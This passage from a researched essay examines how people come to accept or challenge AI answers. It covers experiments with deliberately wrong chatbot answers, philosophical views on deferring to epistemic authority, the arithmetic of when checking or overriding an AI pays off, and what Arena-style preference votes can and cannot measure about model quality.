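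A wrong answer cost as much as a right one earned, and declining to answer cost nothing, so answering made sense only for someone who was more than 50% sure. In the third experiment, people with AI and money at stake lost about six cents per question on average, when they could have lost nothing by declining every question. Those without AI lost about half a cent.

In the fourth experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, much as some search engines now place an AI summary above their results. With no money at stake, people without AI got 27% of the questions right, and those who saw the AI's answer got 7%. The two groups presumably remembered the films equally well, so the AI did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge. Roughly three quarters of the right answers they would otherwise have given were lost. Marcoccia and colleagues contrast this with older research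 on advice, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way from their own view towards an adviser's.

The experiments used the model Step 3.5 Flash. Three newer models that the researchers tried all got the hardest question wrong, about what one character drives, but were often right on the others. People who ask a current chatbot about these films would get far fewer wrong answers than the participants did.

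### Why an available answer is hard to refuse

One explanation the researchers offer is that people treat fluency as a sign of competence. Marcoccia and colleagues use the word "epistemia" for accepting an AI's output because it sounds plausible and coherent. This explanation fits the results, but neither team varied how fluent the answers were, so we don't know whether participants would have resisted the same wrong answers if they had been clumsily written.

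Following an answer also saves effort. This fits the puzzle results well, since reading "10 cents" is easier than doing the algebra, and people overrode more wrong answers when they had a reason to work harder. It explains less about the film results, because extra effort seems to have helped little there. In the last two experiments, people without AI got about 27% right whether or not they had money at stake.

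Marcoccia and colleagues also suggest that people need less confidence to answer a question when an AI's answer is available. For example, someone who normally says "I don't know" unless they are at least 60% sure might settle for 40%. But the AI could instead leave their threshold at 60% and make them feel 75% sure. In either case, they would say "I don't know" less often.

In the second experiment, the AI seems to have raised participants' confidence considerably. The rise from about 30 to 76 reported earlier was among people with no money at stake. With money at stake, average confidence was 38 without AI and 74 with it. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not separate the possible mechanisms. Researchers could test whether the threshold moved as well by comparing how often people decline when they report the same confidence with and without AI. The distinction matters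 because asking people to be stricter might help if their standards have slipped, but not if they wrongly believe they have met them.

### Was following the AI a reasonable bet?

Both teams made the AI fail far more often than a typical user would expect. Participants were used to assistants like ChatGPT being usually right, and nobody warned them that this one was different. People who think the AI is more reliable than they are will reasonably follow it when they disagree with it. Nave accepts much of this argument. He told The Capitol Forum that surrendering to the AI makes sense when it is right, though users can't know in advance when it will be.

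The film experiments fit this reply fairly well. In the second experiment, people who had AI and money at stake were 74% confident on average, and under the payment rule anyone that sure of an answer should give it. Their choice followed from their confidence, and they were confident because the researchers had chosen questions that the AI would get wrong.

We should also expect people to be somewhat more confident when they trust their source. In the first puzzle experiment, average confidence was 77.0% with AI and 65.3% without it. The people who used AI would have been overconfident even without it, since those who didn't use it got only 45.8% right.

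The reply explains less well why confidence depended so little on whether the chatbot was right. In the third puzzle experiment, participants rated their confidence after each answer, before any feedback. Their ratings averaged 82.2% with AI available and 77.5% on the puzzle without it. Shaw and Nave found no significant difference in confidence between puzzles where the chatbot was right and puzzles where it was wrong. Yet a quick check would often have exposed the chatbot's error, and people who tried one and couldn't make the numbers add up should have felt less sure.

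A chatbot's good reputation can justify accepting its answers unchecked, but it doesn't make a wrong answer look right to someone who does check. The fact that confidence stayed level is therefore better evidence that people barely checked than the number who followed the chatbot. Confidence was still somewhat related to accuracy, as a ten-point rise in confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right across puzzles with AI available.

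A wrong answer cost a participant only ten or twenty cents, so the stakes were much lower than in a decision such as what dose of a medicine to take. Participants also had little chance to learn that the AI was unreliable, because the tasks were short and most participants received no feedback. Someone who consulted the chatbot on half of the puzzles saw three or four answers, of which perhaps two were wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people give up saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

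### When people stop trusting a machine

Older research found almost the opposite problem. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to act as admissions officers and use application details to predict how well business students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions more accurately. Some participants first saw their own predictions, the model's or both for 15 students, along with each student's true ranking. All participants then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

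People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it beat a human forecaster. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results had seen the model do better. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves, although those errors were larger than the model's. Preferring their own forecasts cost people money, since these earned them $1.38 on average and the model's would have earned them $1.78.

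These participants learned the true ranking every time, and the model missed it by about 23 percentile points on average, so they repeatedly saw it err. Most of Shaw and Nave's participants got no such feedback. Both sets of results make sense if people trust a model less after seeing it make mistakes but accept the mistakes they don't notice. As models improve, users will see fewer errors and so have fewer reasons to trust them less.

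The admissions task also forced people to choose one forecaster for all ten students. A chatbot user can accept one answer and reject the next, which may make a known flaw easier to tolerate. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its forecasts even slightly. Shaw and Nave's participants who received rewards and feedback could also decide case by case, and they rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers while still accepting its right ones.

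In newer work with generative AI, people react less strongly to visible errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

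People bid less for the tool after seeing it fail more often, but their bids apparently changed too little. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate they had seen, the chance to use it was worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five, yet bids fell by only six cents. The group that had seen the best performance bid furthest below the tool's value, which looks like underreliance. This comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their skill at it. Some may also have disliked the risk of paying for nothing.

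Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complicated ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Earlier experiments with predictive models had found that people judged a model more harshly for mistakes on tasks described as easy. If the newer result carries over to chatbots, a mistake on an easy task, such as counting mugs, will not alarm users much more than a mistake on a hard one.

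Distrusting AI in general doesn't always help people resist a particular answer. Blanchard and colleagues' review of chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff describes an experiment that made people more skeptical of AI as a source, but specific false claims influenced them about as much as before. The review also discusses a study that logged how 77 people worked with a chatbot that included planted errors. Some of the most reliant users hesitated over the misinformation but accepted it anyway. The review found little evidence from real customers, so we don't know how often they respond in either way.

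People can also become more willing to override an AI when its advice is good. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice that was always appropriate. Participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted less of the advice as the session went on. The researchers attribute this to the effort of repeatedly comparing the advice with their own opinion, and the decline was smaller when the AI gave no advice on some decisions.

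## Deciding when a challenge is worth making

Someone who stops trusting their doubts about an AI's answers may have good reason to. As the AI improves, a larger share of those doubts are mistaken, even if the person is as good at spotting errors as ever. Whether to keep challenging answers depends a good deal on the kind of challenge, because a doubt too weak to justify overriding an answer may still justify checking it.

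### How often a doubt is right

Suppose a person doubts half of an AI's wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. The table shows what happens when this person asks each of three models 1,000 questions.

| AI accuracy | Wrong answers doubted | Right answers doubted | Share of doubts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| 95% | 25 | 95 | 21% |
| 99% | 5 | 99 | 5% |

The person's skill is the same in every row. The share of doubts that are correct falls because there are fewer wrong answers to doubt and more right ones. Someone who follows up every doubt about the 80% model finds an error more than half the time. With the 99% model, they find no error 99 times out of 104, and they will probably conclude that their instincts are poor and start ignoring them. The prevalence effect may also lead them to doubt fewer answers.

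Even with the 99% model, though, a person's doubts help identify the answers most worth checking, although those doubts are usually mistaken. An answer they doubt has about a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong, compared with about 1 in 180 for an answer they don't doubt.

A good overall record can also hide a weakness in one subject. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 questions are about local taxes, and the model gets 8 of those wrong but only 2 of the other 960. It is still right 99% of the time overall, and about 5% of the person's doubts are correct, as before. But 56% of their doubts about taxes are correct, compared with about 1% of their other doubts. A person who has learned to ignore their doubts after a hundred false alarms about recipes and train times will ignore their doubts about taxes too.

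### Checking and overriding

If a check always shows whether an answer is right, it is worth making when the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss the error would cause, exceeds the effort of checking. With the 99% model, the person makes 104 checks to find 5 errors, so a check is worthwhile when the loss from an error is more than about 21 times the effort of checking. The threshold is about 5 times for the 95% model and about 2 times for the 80% model.

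With the best of these models, then, a three-minute check of an answer the person doubts is worthwhile if an error would be worse for them than losing about an hour. A mistake about a drug dose or a tax deadline is easily that bad, unlike one about film trivia. If the person doesn't doubt the answer, an error would have to be as bad as losing about nine hours to justify the check.

Many checks don't establish whether an answer is right. If a check reveals only half of the errors, the loss from an error has to be about 42 times the cost of the check for the check to be worthwhile. A patient who misreads a leaflet while checking an answer may also end up with a worse one.

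A person who overrides an AI assumes that their own view is better. If they rejected every answer they doubted from the 99% accurate model, they would reject 99 right answers to avoid 5 wrong ones, and would still have to find the right answers in those 5 cases. So it can be sensible to lose nearly all confidence in overriding an AI but still check its answers.

### When the user has an answer of their own

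A user who already has an answer can estimate how likely it is to beat the AI's. Take a yes-or-no question, and let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *h* the user's. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Assuming that their errors are independent, the user is right and the AI wrong with probability *h*(1 − *a*), and the AI is right and the user wrong with probability *a*(1 − *h*). The chance that the user is right, given that they disagree, is therefore

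P(user right) = *h*(1 − *a*) / [*h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*)].

If an AI answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a user answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent, the user will be right in about 11% of their disagreements (0.035 / 0.32). A user who is right 90% of the time would be right in about a third of the disagreements, and a user would have to be as accurate as the AI to be right in half.

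The user's errors and the AI's are rarely independent. Questions that are hard for the AI may be hard for the user too, and both may have picked up the same popular misconception. Shared errors make the user less likely to be right when the AI is wrong, which weakens the case for a challenge. But even if the user were right every time the AI was wrong, they would be right in only 14% of their disagreements, assuming overall accuracies of 70% for the user and 95% for the AI.

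A user has a much stronger case if they know more about the question at hand than they usually do. Someone who read a clause in their lease this morning might be 99% reliable about what it says. If the AI is still 95% reliable on such questions, the user is right in about 84% of their disagreements.

The AI may also lack a fact that the user has. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a new symptom but forgets to mention that she stopped taking a drug last week. Even if the chatbot is right 95% of the time when people describe their cases fully, that figure doesn't apply to her. She can challenge the answer by adding the missing fact and asking again, which is probably better than accepting the advice or replacing it with her own diagnosis.

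It can also be reasonable to override an AI answer that is probably right. If a chatbot identifies a wild mushroom as edible and the user thinks it is poisonous, the user may well be wrong, but throwing away an edible mushroom does far less harm than eating a poisonous one. If the user has an 11% chance of being right, overriding the AI makes sense when wrongly following it would be more than about eight times as bad as wrongly overriding it.

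All of this assumes that users form their own view before reading the AI's answer. People who read the answer first may absorb it, as many of Shaw and Nave's participants seem to have done. If so, their agreement adds little evidence that the answer is right.

### Choosing whom to believe

People faced the same problem with human experts long before chatbots. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice who can't judge the subject themselves can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can still find out whether a witness was there and has good eyesight.

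He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree, assessments by people qualified to judge them (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Experts' arguments are hard for a novice to use because many of the statements in them are "esoteric", meaning the novice can't tell whether they are true. But a novice can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other has no reply, which Goldman accepts as some evidence of greater expertise. He is much warier of quick, smooth replies, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing more. A chatbot may answer every objection only because it always produces an answer.

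Track records are more promising because a novice can check some of what an expert says (the "exoteric" statements), though perhaps only later. A chatbot user could note which answers about their boiler or tax return turned out to be right. But few people keep such notes, and a record that mixes subjects can mislead, as the example of local taxes showed.

### Should an authority's view replace one's own?

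Goldman asks which expert to believe, while Linda Zagzebski asks what to do with one's own reasons after finding an authority. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she restates the answer from her 2012 book that the authority's belief is a reason to believe the same thing, and that it replaces one's other reasons instead of being added to them. Philosophers call this pre-emption. She thinks it is justified when a person conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out themselves.

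Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, explains the usual argument for pre-emption: if an authority reliably does better than you, mixing in your own opinion can only make you less accurate. In the earlier example, a user who always adopts the AI's answer is right 95% of the time. The user's own answer differs from the AI's on 32% of questions, and if the user overrides the AI on a random half of those, their accuracy drops to 82.5%.

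But people can be selective about when they override the AI. A user who overrode it only about the lease they had just read would do better than one who never overrode it. This is the main attraction of the rival "total evidence" view, on which people give the authority's opinion heavy weight but consider it together with their own reasons. On most questions the AI's opinion would outweigh the user's, and the two views would lead to the same answer. They lead to different answers when the user's own evidence is unusually strong.

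Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), argues that pre-emption has especially bad results when the person and the authority already agree. A student who has understood a proof, for example, would have to believe the theorem because a mathematician does, and no longer because of the proof. Lackey, in *To preempt or not to preempt*, argues that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own reasons with the authority's. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a narrower form of pre-emption that lets a layperson rationally disagree in a limited range of cases.

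Whether an AI can be an authority depends on how we define the term. Some philosophers think an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for them. Lange, like Rico Hauswald before him, puts more weight on reliability, and thinks some AI systems could qualify. Part of his case is that AI systems already seem to act as authorities, but this won't persuade anyone who doubts that they do. For someone deciding whether to follow an answer, though, the system's reliability on that subject matters more than whether it has beliefs.

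Lange nonetheless rejects pre-emption for AI. He worries that an AI's strong record will make people assume it has already considered whatever they know, and that AI systems show none of the hesitation that can reveal a human expert's mistakes. He also objects that a user who replaces their own reasons with an unexplained output has no reasons left. These objections apply more to a program that only labels X-rays than to current chatbots, which give reasons and sometimes express doubt. But the tests of easy questions showed that chatbots often express no doubt when they are wrong.

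His alternative is to defer to a proven AI by default and to withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- The question falls outside the subjects on which the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

This is a sensible list, but ordinary users will find parts of it hard to apply. Few know which subjects their chatbot has been tested on, and people who rarely notice errors won't notice that they recur. The last condition is the easiest to use, since people often know what they left out of a question. Lange thinks few current systems meet his standard for an authority, though some medical imaging systems come close.

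### How people and AI do together

People are not very good at deciding when to follow an AI. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 experiments comparing people working with AI, people alone and AI alone. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

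*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that people and AI together typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, and beat both when the people were better. It adds that the review found no overall effect either way in studies from 2022 and 2023. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from the review in which people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. If people can accept the AI's answers but still end up less accurate than the AI, they must have changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

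Most of that evidence came from older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, in which people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone. In those, people with AI fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations, or by 0.20 after the researchers removed outlying experiments.

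So the problem persists with newer AI, though we can't tell from the result how much of the shortfall came from needless overrides. Some of it may come from people who were better than the AI and followed it anyway. The comparison is also demanding, because the researchers identify the better performer after seeing the results, while a user has to guess in advance. The studies varied widely and measured speed and creative quality as well as accuracy.

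Vaccaro and colleagues found that working with AI improved on people working alone by more when the AI gave explanations. Results on both comparisons were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. These are only associations, but the second suggests that people may do better doing their own part of the work than judging every AI answer.

People can trust an AI too much or too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Their accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong, and experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In a 2022 experiment, recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. But the paper also cites evidence that people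 give too little weight to an AI that is right.

AI is now far ahead of physicians in some medical cases. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that can ask for more information, order tests and revise its diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

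If the physician's and the AI's errors were independent, then when only one of them had the right diagnosis, the physician would be right about 10% of the time on the complex cases and 18% on the emergency ones. The true figures are probably lower, since cases the AI gets wrong are likely to be hard for a physician too. On both kinds of case, a lone physician who routinely overrode the AI would do much worse than one who followed it.

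However, the cases were simulations. A doctor on a ward can see that a patient is in more pain than the notes suggest, and a specialist team would probably have done better than the individual physicians in the study. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers there and at Harvard Medical School had already tested an OpenAI model on cases that included real emergency patients, and it matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

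### Reasons to question a better system

A widely used model can give the same wrong answer about a drug to everyone who asks, whereas a doctor's mistaken belief affects that doctor's patients. But a person deciding whether to check an answer has little reason to count what other people would gain. Suppose that each error found with the 99% model spares ten other people the same mistake. If their losses count too, a check is worthwhile once the harm an error does to each person is about twice the burden of checking, instead of 21 times. Others benefit only if the user reports the error, rather than quietly going with their own answer, and someone corrects it.

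Shared errors are also harder to find by comparing answers. Doctors with different training tend to make different mistakes, so a second opinion can expose them. A second chatbot helps less because different models tend to fail on the same questions. The research group Forethought points out that AI-written text becomes training data for later models, so those models could repeat a mistake that nobody challenges.

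Some questions depend on values as well as facts. A chatbot may know more than a family does about the course of dementia and about care homes, and still be wrong about whether their mother should move into one, since that also depends on how much she minds leaving her house and what her children are willing to give up. Such questions have no agreed set of right answers against which to measure accuracy, so the argument from track records doesn't apply. Zagzebski defends authority in morality and religion, where she thinks people can recognise the wise. Even if she is right, an AI's success at diagnosis or mathematics isn't evidence of that kind of wisdom.

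People who have to answer for a decision have a further reason to question the AI. A judge who refuses bail owes the defendant reasons specific to that defendant, so it isn't enough to say that the system is usually right. Lange distinguishes this kind of argument from his own case for human oversight, which is that someone has to notice when the AI is working outside its subject or has missed a fact. Both arguments give people a reason to ask for the reasoning behind an answer, but having that reason doesn't make their own answer more likely to be right.

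### The harm in needless overrides

Overriding a system that is usually right also does harm, which is easy to miss because nobody blames the AI for it. In the yes-or-no example, a user who overrode the AI at every disagreement would correct 35 wrong answers per 1,000 questions but change 285 right answers to wrong ones. If the questions were about whether to see a doctor urgently, some of those 285 errors would cause serious harm.

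Experts may be especially prone to dismissing correct AI advice. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, particularly when it contradicted their first diagnosis, and those who dismissed it were more likely to get the diagnosis wrong. In another study they cite, radiologists in two of three hospital departments stopped using the AI's recommendations because evaluating them was too burdensome. Encouraging these doctors to be more confident in their own judgement could easily make their patients worse off.

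Checking avoids most of this harm, but it takes time. If each check takes three minutes, following up every doubt about the 99% model would take more than five hours per 1,000 questions and find five errors. That is a lot of time to spend on recipes, but it is well worth spending if one of the errors is a dangerous dose.

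## Answering the prompt "Which response do you prefer?"

ChatGPT and similar products show users thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and side-by-side choices between responses during conversations. People who want to compare models can also vote on public sites. The best known is Arena, which launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena.

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and reads answers from two anonymous models. They can vote for either answer, call a tie or mark both as bad, and they see the models' names only after voting. In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and more than 82 million votes in total. The French government runs a smaller, similar site called Compar:IA.

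### What companies do with the choices

In *Stupid Feature*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes the wording in ChatGPT: "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." Google gives more detail about votes in AI Studio, its site for developers. According to its *Feedback* policy, Google records the prompt, any uploaded files, both answers, the person's choice and details such as which model wrote the answer. It uses them to improve its products and machine learning technology. Voting is voluntary, and Google asks people not to vote on conversations that contain personal or confidential information.

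Arena uses votes to rank models publicly. According to Arena's *How It Works*, it also shares some of the feedback with model developers. Some developers test models there before releasing them. In an earlier post, LMArena told voters that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained". Users can't learn from these statements what happened to a particular vote. It might have gone into the training data for a reward model, or only helped a company choose between two versions of a model.

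Some users find the question annoying or impossible to answer. The person who started the *Stupid Feature* thread once got two answers that differed only in the capitalisation of the first word. At other times both answers were completely wrong, and ChatGPT still asked which was better. In *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, Young (2025) admits to skipping the question or choosing at random when short of time, partly because ChatGPT cut off the edges of both answers on a tablet. Young also wanted a comment field to say things like "both were too similar", and objected to getting the question during a conversation about a parent's illness. A few forum posts aren't enough to estimate how often people choose at random, but they show why some votes contain no judgement.

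### What a vote measures

A vote for one answer over another is a relative judgement. It shows only which answer the person preferred, so both could be excellent or useless. A thumbs down or a vote for "both are bad" is an absolute judgement, because the voter compares the answers with their own standard. If a product only lets people choose between the two answers, a voter who thinks both are bad can't say so.

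Users challenge the AI when they mark both answers as bad, but usually not when they pick the better one, because they can do that without doubting either answer. A company could therefore collect millions of these preferences and learn very little about how willing its users are to challenge an answer.

A relative vote is more useful for finding out which of two models people prefer, but a small lead may be due to luck. Lee measures the size of a lead by the preference margin, which is the share of votes for one model minus one half. If 56% of voters prefer a model, the margin is 0.06. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for the number of votes needed to detect a margin *δ*:

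*n* ≈ 2.63 / *δ*².

With that many votes, a standard test has a 90% chance of detecting a real preference (90% power) and a 5% chance of reporting a preference when there is none. The constant comes from the usual formula for such tests. When opinion is nearly even, the vote share in a sample of *n* votes typically varies by about 0.5/√*n*. The margin has to be 3.242 times that, which is the sum of 1.960 for the 5% false-positive rate and 1.282 for the 90% power. Solving for *n* gives the rule.

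The rule gives about 731 votes for a model that 56% of voters prefer. Halving the margin quadruples the number, so the rule gives about 2,900 for a model that 53% prefer.

Many of the Chatbot Arena pairs that Lee studied were much easier to separate. Among those with at least 200 votes, the median margin was 0.32, meaning about 82% of voters preferred the same model, and 26 votes would have been enough to detect it. But 17.6% of these pairs had margins of 0.10 or less. A margin of 0.10 takes 263 votes to detect, and a margin of 0.05 takes 1,052. In a separate dataset where people could run programs before choosing between them, 41% of the comparisons had margins that small.

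These numbers are best cases because Lee leaves out ties and assumes that votes are independent. Lee warns that a company shouldn't conclude that two models are equally good just because a few hundred votes produce no clear winner. Distributing the votes more cleverly across prompts doesn't help much unless a few kinds of prompt reveal most of the difference between the models.

### When fewer voters can tell

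As models improve, fewer voters may be able to tell which answer is better. Suppose one answer is better, a share *k* of voters can tell, and the rest guess. The better answer then gets *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 of the votes, which is *k*/2 more than half. Detecting that lead takes about 66 votes if 40% of voters can tell, but about 1,050 if only 10% can.

People who can't judge the content may choose the answer that is longer or looks tidier, rather than guess at random. Suppose these surface cues lead them to the worse answer 60% of the time. The better answer then gets *k* + 0.4(1 − *k*) of the votes. The table compares the two cases.

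| Voters who can tell | Better answer's share, others guess | Votes needed | Better answer's share, others follow the cue | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 66 | 64% | 134 |
| 20% | 60% | 263 | 52% | 6,575 |
| 10% | 55% | 1,052 | 46% | 1,644 (worse answer wins) |
| 5% | 52.5% | 4,208 | 43% | 537 (worse answer wins) |

When 10% of voters can tell which answer is better and the rest follow the cue, the better answer gets 46% of the votes. Collecting more votes then makes the worse answer more likely to win, from about three times in four with 100 votes to about 99 times in 100 with 1,000. In this example, the better answer is more likely to win only if more than one voter in six can recognise it.

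The last row is the most misleading for a company. When only 5% of voters can tell which answer is better, the worse answer has a clearer lead than when 10% can, so fewer votes are needed to make that lead statistically significant. A company that checked only for significance would be quite sure that the worse answer was better.

Random votes do less harm than votes that follow a cue, because they favour neither answer. If half of all users chose at random, the margin would halve and the company would need four times as many votes for the same certainty, but it would still tend to find the right winner.

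A margin near zero is hard to interpret for the same reason. The two answers may be equally good, or one may be better in a way that few people notice. Voters may also want different things, with half preferring a short answer and half a thorough one.

### How much appearance matters

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, looked for surface cues in about 137,000 French-language votes from Compar:IA. They measured each answer's formatting, length and vocabulary as it stood when the person voted, and controlled for which models had written the two answers.

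An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning. The same advantage in length went with 8.3% higher odds, and in varied vocabulary with 16.8% higher odds. If two answers would otherwise split the vote evenly, 11% higher odds mean about 52.6% of the votes. An answer with all three advantages would get about 58%, close to the 60% in the example above.

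But these are only associations. A longer answer may be more complete, and varied vocabulary may reflect better writing. Adjusting the ranking for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, but comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured ability any better. Bold text mattered less in conversations with several turns. People may pay less attention to formatting once they have read more, but those who chose to continue may also have differed from those who stopped.

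In July 2026, Arena compared votes with factual accuracy. It extracted more than 2 million checkable claims from real conversations and used AI search agents to estimate whether each was true. In ordinary text conversations, models made about five checkable claims per answer, and 87% were true, which leaves roughly two false claims in every three answers. Models that people preferred were only slightly more accurate on average, and most of the top-ranked models lost points when Arena gave accuracy some weight in the ranking.

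Voters can have good reasons to prefer a response with more false claims. A model that refuses to answer makes no false claims but is no help, so voters reasonably mark it down. A long answer may deserve to win despite a minor mistake. But the weak relationship is also what we would expect if voters missed many of the false claims. Arena introduced the new ranking partly because checking facts by hand is slow and people increasingly ask about subjects they don't know.

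Replacing human voters with AI judges causes a different problem. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do.

### Sixteen months of votes on unchanged models

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that Chatbot Arena voters became harder to please between May 2023 and August 2024. One might expect the opposite if people were losing the ability or the will to judge AI answers. The study used 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, and included only models whose versions did not change, such as dated releases that companies had promised to leave alone. Voters did not know which models they were judging, so a model's reputation could not affect the result.

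For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose from a low base by 1.71 percentage points a month, and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The table gives this and related results.

| Outcome on the same pair of models | Change per month, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| "Both are bad", whole period | +1.71 |
| "Both are bad", 2024 only | +1.91 |
| "Both are bad", same voter over time | +1.90 |
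| "Both are bad", same voter judging the same pair again | +2.30 |
| "Both are bad", first recorded vote, by month of arrival | +1.25 |
| Ties, whole period | −0.09 |
| Stronger model's share of votes for one answer, 2024 only | 0.00 |

Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024. The share of "Both are bad" votes rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Across the whole site, however, the share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Models had become much better by then, and a typical one from the later month had an expected score of about 78% against a typical one from the earlier month. People had become harder to please at about the same rate as the models improved.

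The researchers considered whether something other than the voters had changed. The rise was still 1.30 points a month for easy prompts in English, which suggests it didn't come from people asking harder questions. It also appeared for models whose answers stayed the same length, which is evidence against companies having altered how they ran the supposedly fixed models. Changes to the website did not explain it either. The rise appeared in all 28 versions of the analysis and was statistically clear in all but one.

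The same voters became harsher over time, so the arrival of new voters can't fully explain the change. Newcomers were also harsher from their first recorded vote, perhaps because they had already used better AI elsewhere. But voters did not become harsher immediately after seeing a strong model, which suggests that their standards rose gradually.

In Chen and colleagues' simple model of these votes, a voter marks both answers as bad when even the better one falls below the voter's threshold. "Both are bad" votes can therefore increase because voters raise their thresholds or read more closely and notice more flaws. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but neither fits the idea that people were becoming more passive.

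### What the drift study says about erosion

The stronger model's share of votes is the better test of whether people could still tell answers apart. If fewer voters could, this share should have fallen towards one half. In 2024, it averaged 66.5% and showed no trend. This is evidence against the simple view that people's judgement steadily gets worse as they use more AI.

The result doesn't rule out a small decline. By the earlier formula, a share of 66.5% means that about 33% of voters recognised the stronger model and the rest guessed. Within the statistical uncertainty, the share could have fallen by 1.9 points over the seven and a half months, which would lower that 33% to about 29%.

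The share fell in 2023. During the first months it was up to 9.4 points below its May level, and from December onwards it stayed 4 to 6 points below. The early figures are weak evidence of erosion because they come from few votes on a small set of models.

A selection effect could also hide a loss of people's ability to recognise the better answer. As people marked more pairs as bad, these dropped out of the votes that favoured one answer. If those pairs were the hardest to judge, the remaining votes would have become easier.

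Arena's voters are volunteers who like comparing models, and the site prompts them for a verdict every time. They can reject both answers with one click, without having to argue with a chatbot that sounds confident. Someone who readily rejects answers on Arena might still accept an answer about their own medicine without checking it. The study also identifies voters by network address, so votes attributed to one person could sometimes come from two people in the same household.

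The votes end in August 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1. Models made more errors then, and the errors were probably easier to see. The study doesn't test whether people can tell today's best models apart.

### GPT-5 against GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Many users complained, mostly about its manner. Fortune (2025) reported that they found it colder, and more like an "overworked secretary" than a friend. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back. According to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, the company had assumed nearly everyone would be happy with an upgrade.

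At that dinner, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that models were still improving quickly, but that they had "already saturated the chat use case" and were not going to get much better at it (Axios, *Sam Altman*, 2025). He may have meant that there was little left to improve in ordinary conversation, or that ordinary users could no longer notice the improvements. In the second case, the answers could still be getting more accurate.

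An anonymous developer built a website where people could compare the two models without knowing which was which. According to VentureBeat, visitors chose between two answers in each of 5, 10 or 20 rounds and then saw which model they had preferred. The developer used the version of GPT-5 that does not reason before answering, and told both models to write short, unformatted answers so that people could not recognise them by their style.

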